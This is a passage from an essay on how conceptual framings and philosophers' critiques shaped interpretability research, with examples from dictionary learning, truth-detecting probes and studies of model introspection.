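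Anthropic could also afford to train very large dictionaries, which most university linguists couldn't. But that doesn't explain why Anthropic spent its money on dictionaries rather than on probes or records of training. The most plausible reason is the belief in hidden features, since Bricken and colleagues say they were looking for them. The linguists' choices are harder to attribute to a framing. They had a theory of grammar, but they also had large collections of sentences in which people had already marked the grammar, which is the kind of data a probe needs.

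### Would clearer concepts lead to better experiments?

If framings affect what researchers try, they may be worth examining. Williams and colleagues think philosophers should do this as regular partners in interpretability research. For example, researchers use "feature" to mean both a direction in the network and what that direction stands for. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. This distinction separates the question of what models represent from the question of what form the representations take.

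Their best evidence comes from cases where a conceptual criticism changed an experiment. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones and titled their paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that such probes failed on new kinds of statements. They also argued that information counts as a belief only if the system uses it to guide its behavior. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new sets of statements to address these failures, and intervened on the model to check that it used the information.

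Research on introspection followed a similar course. Early studies measured whether a model's reports about itself were accurate. The philosopher Robert Long pointed out that a model could give accurate reports without introspecting, because its training data contains a great deal about systems like itself. An accuracy score would have missed this distinction, so he and a group of interpretability researchers compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of a second model trained on the first one's outputs. If the first model predicts itself better, it probably has information that an observer lacks.

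Williams and colleagues chose these examples to support their case, and they admit that such exchanges are still the exception. Researchers can also clarify their own concepts, as the computer scientists Hewitt and Liang did when they separated what a network represents from what a probe has learned. Philosophers probably have the advantage of more time for such questions and of knowing the older arguments, which matters in a field whose guides often start with work from 2021.
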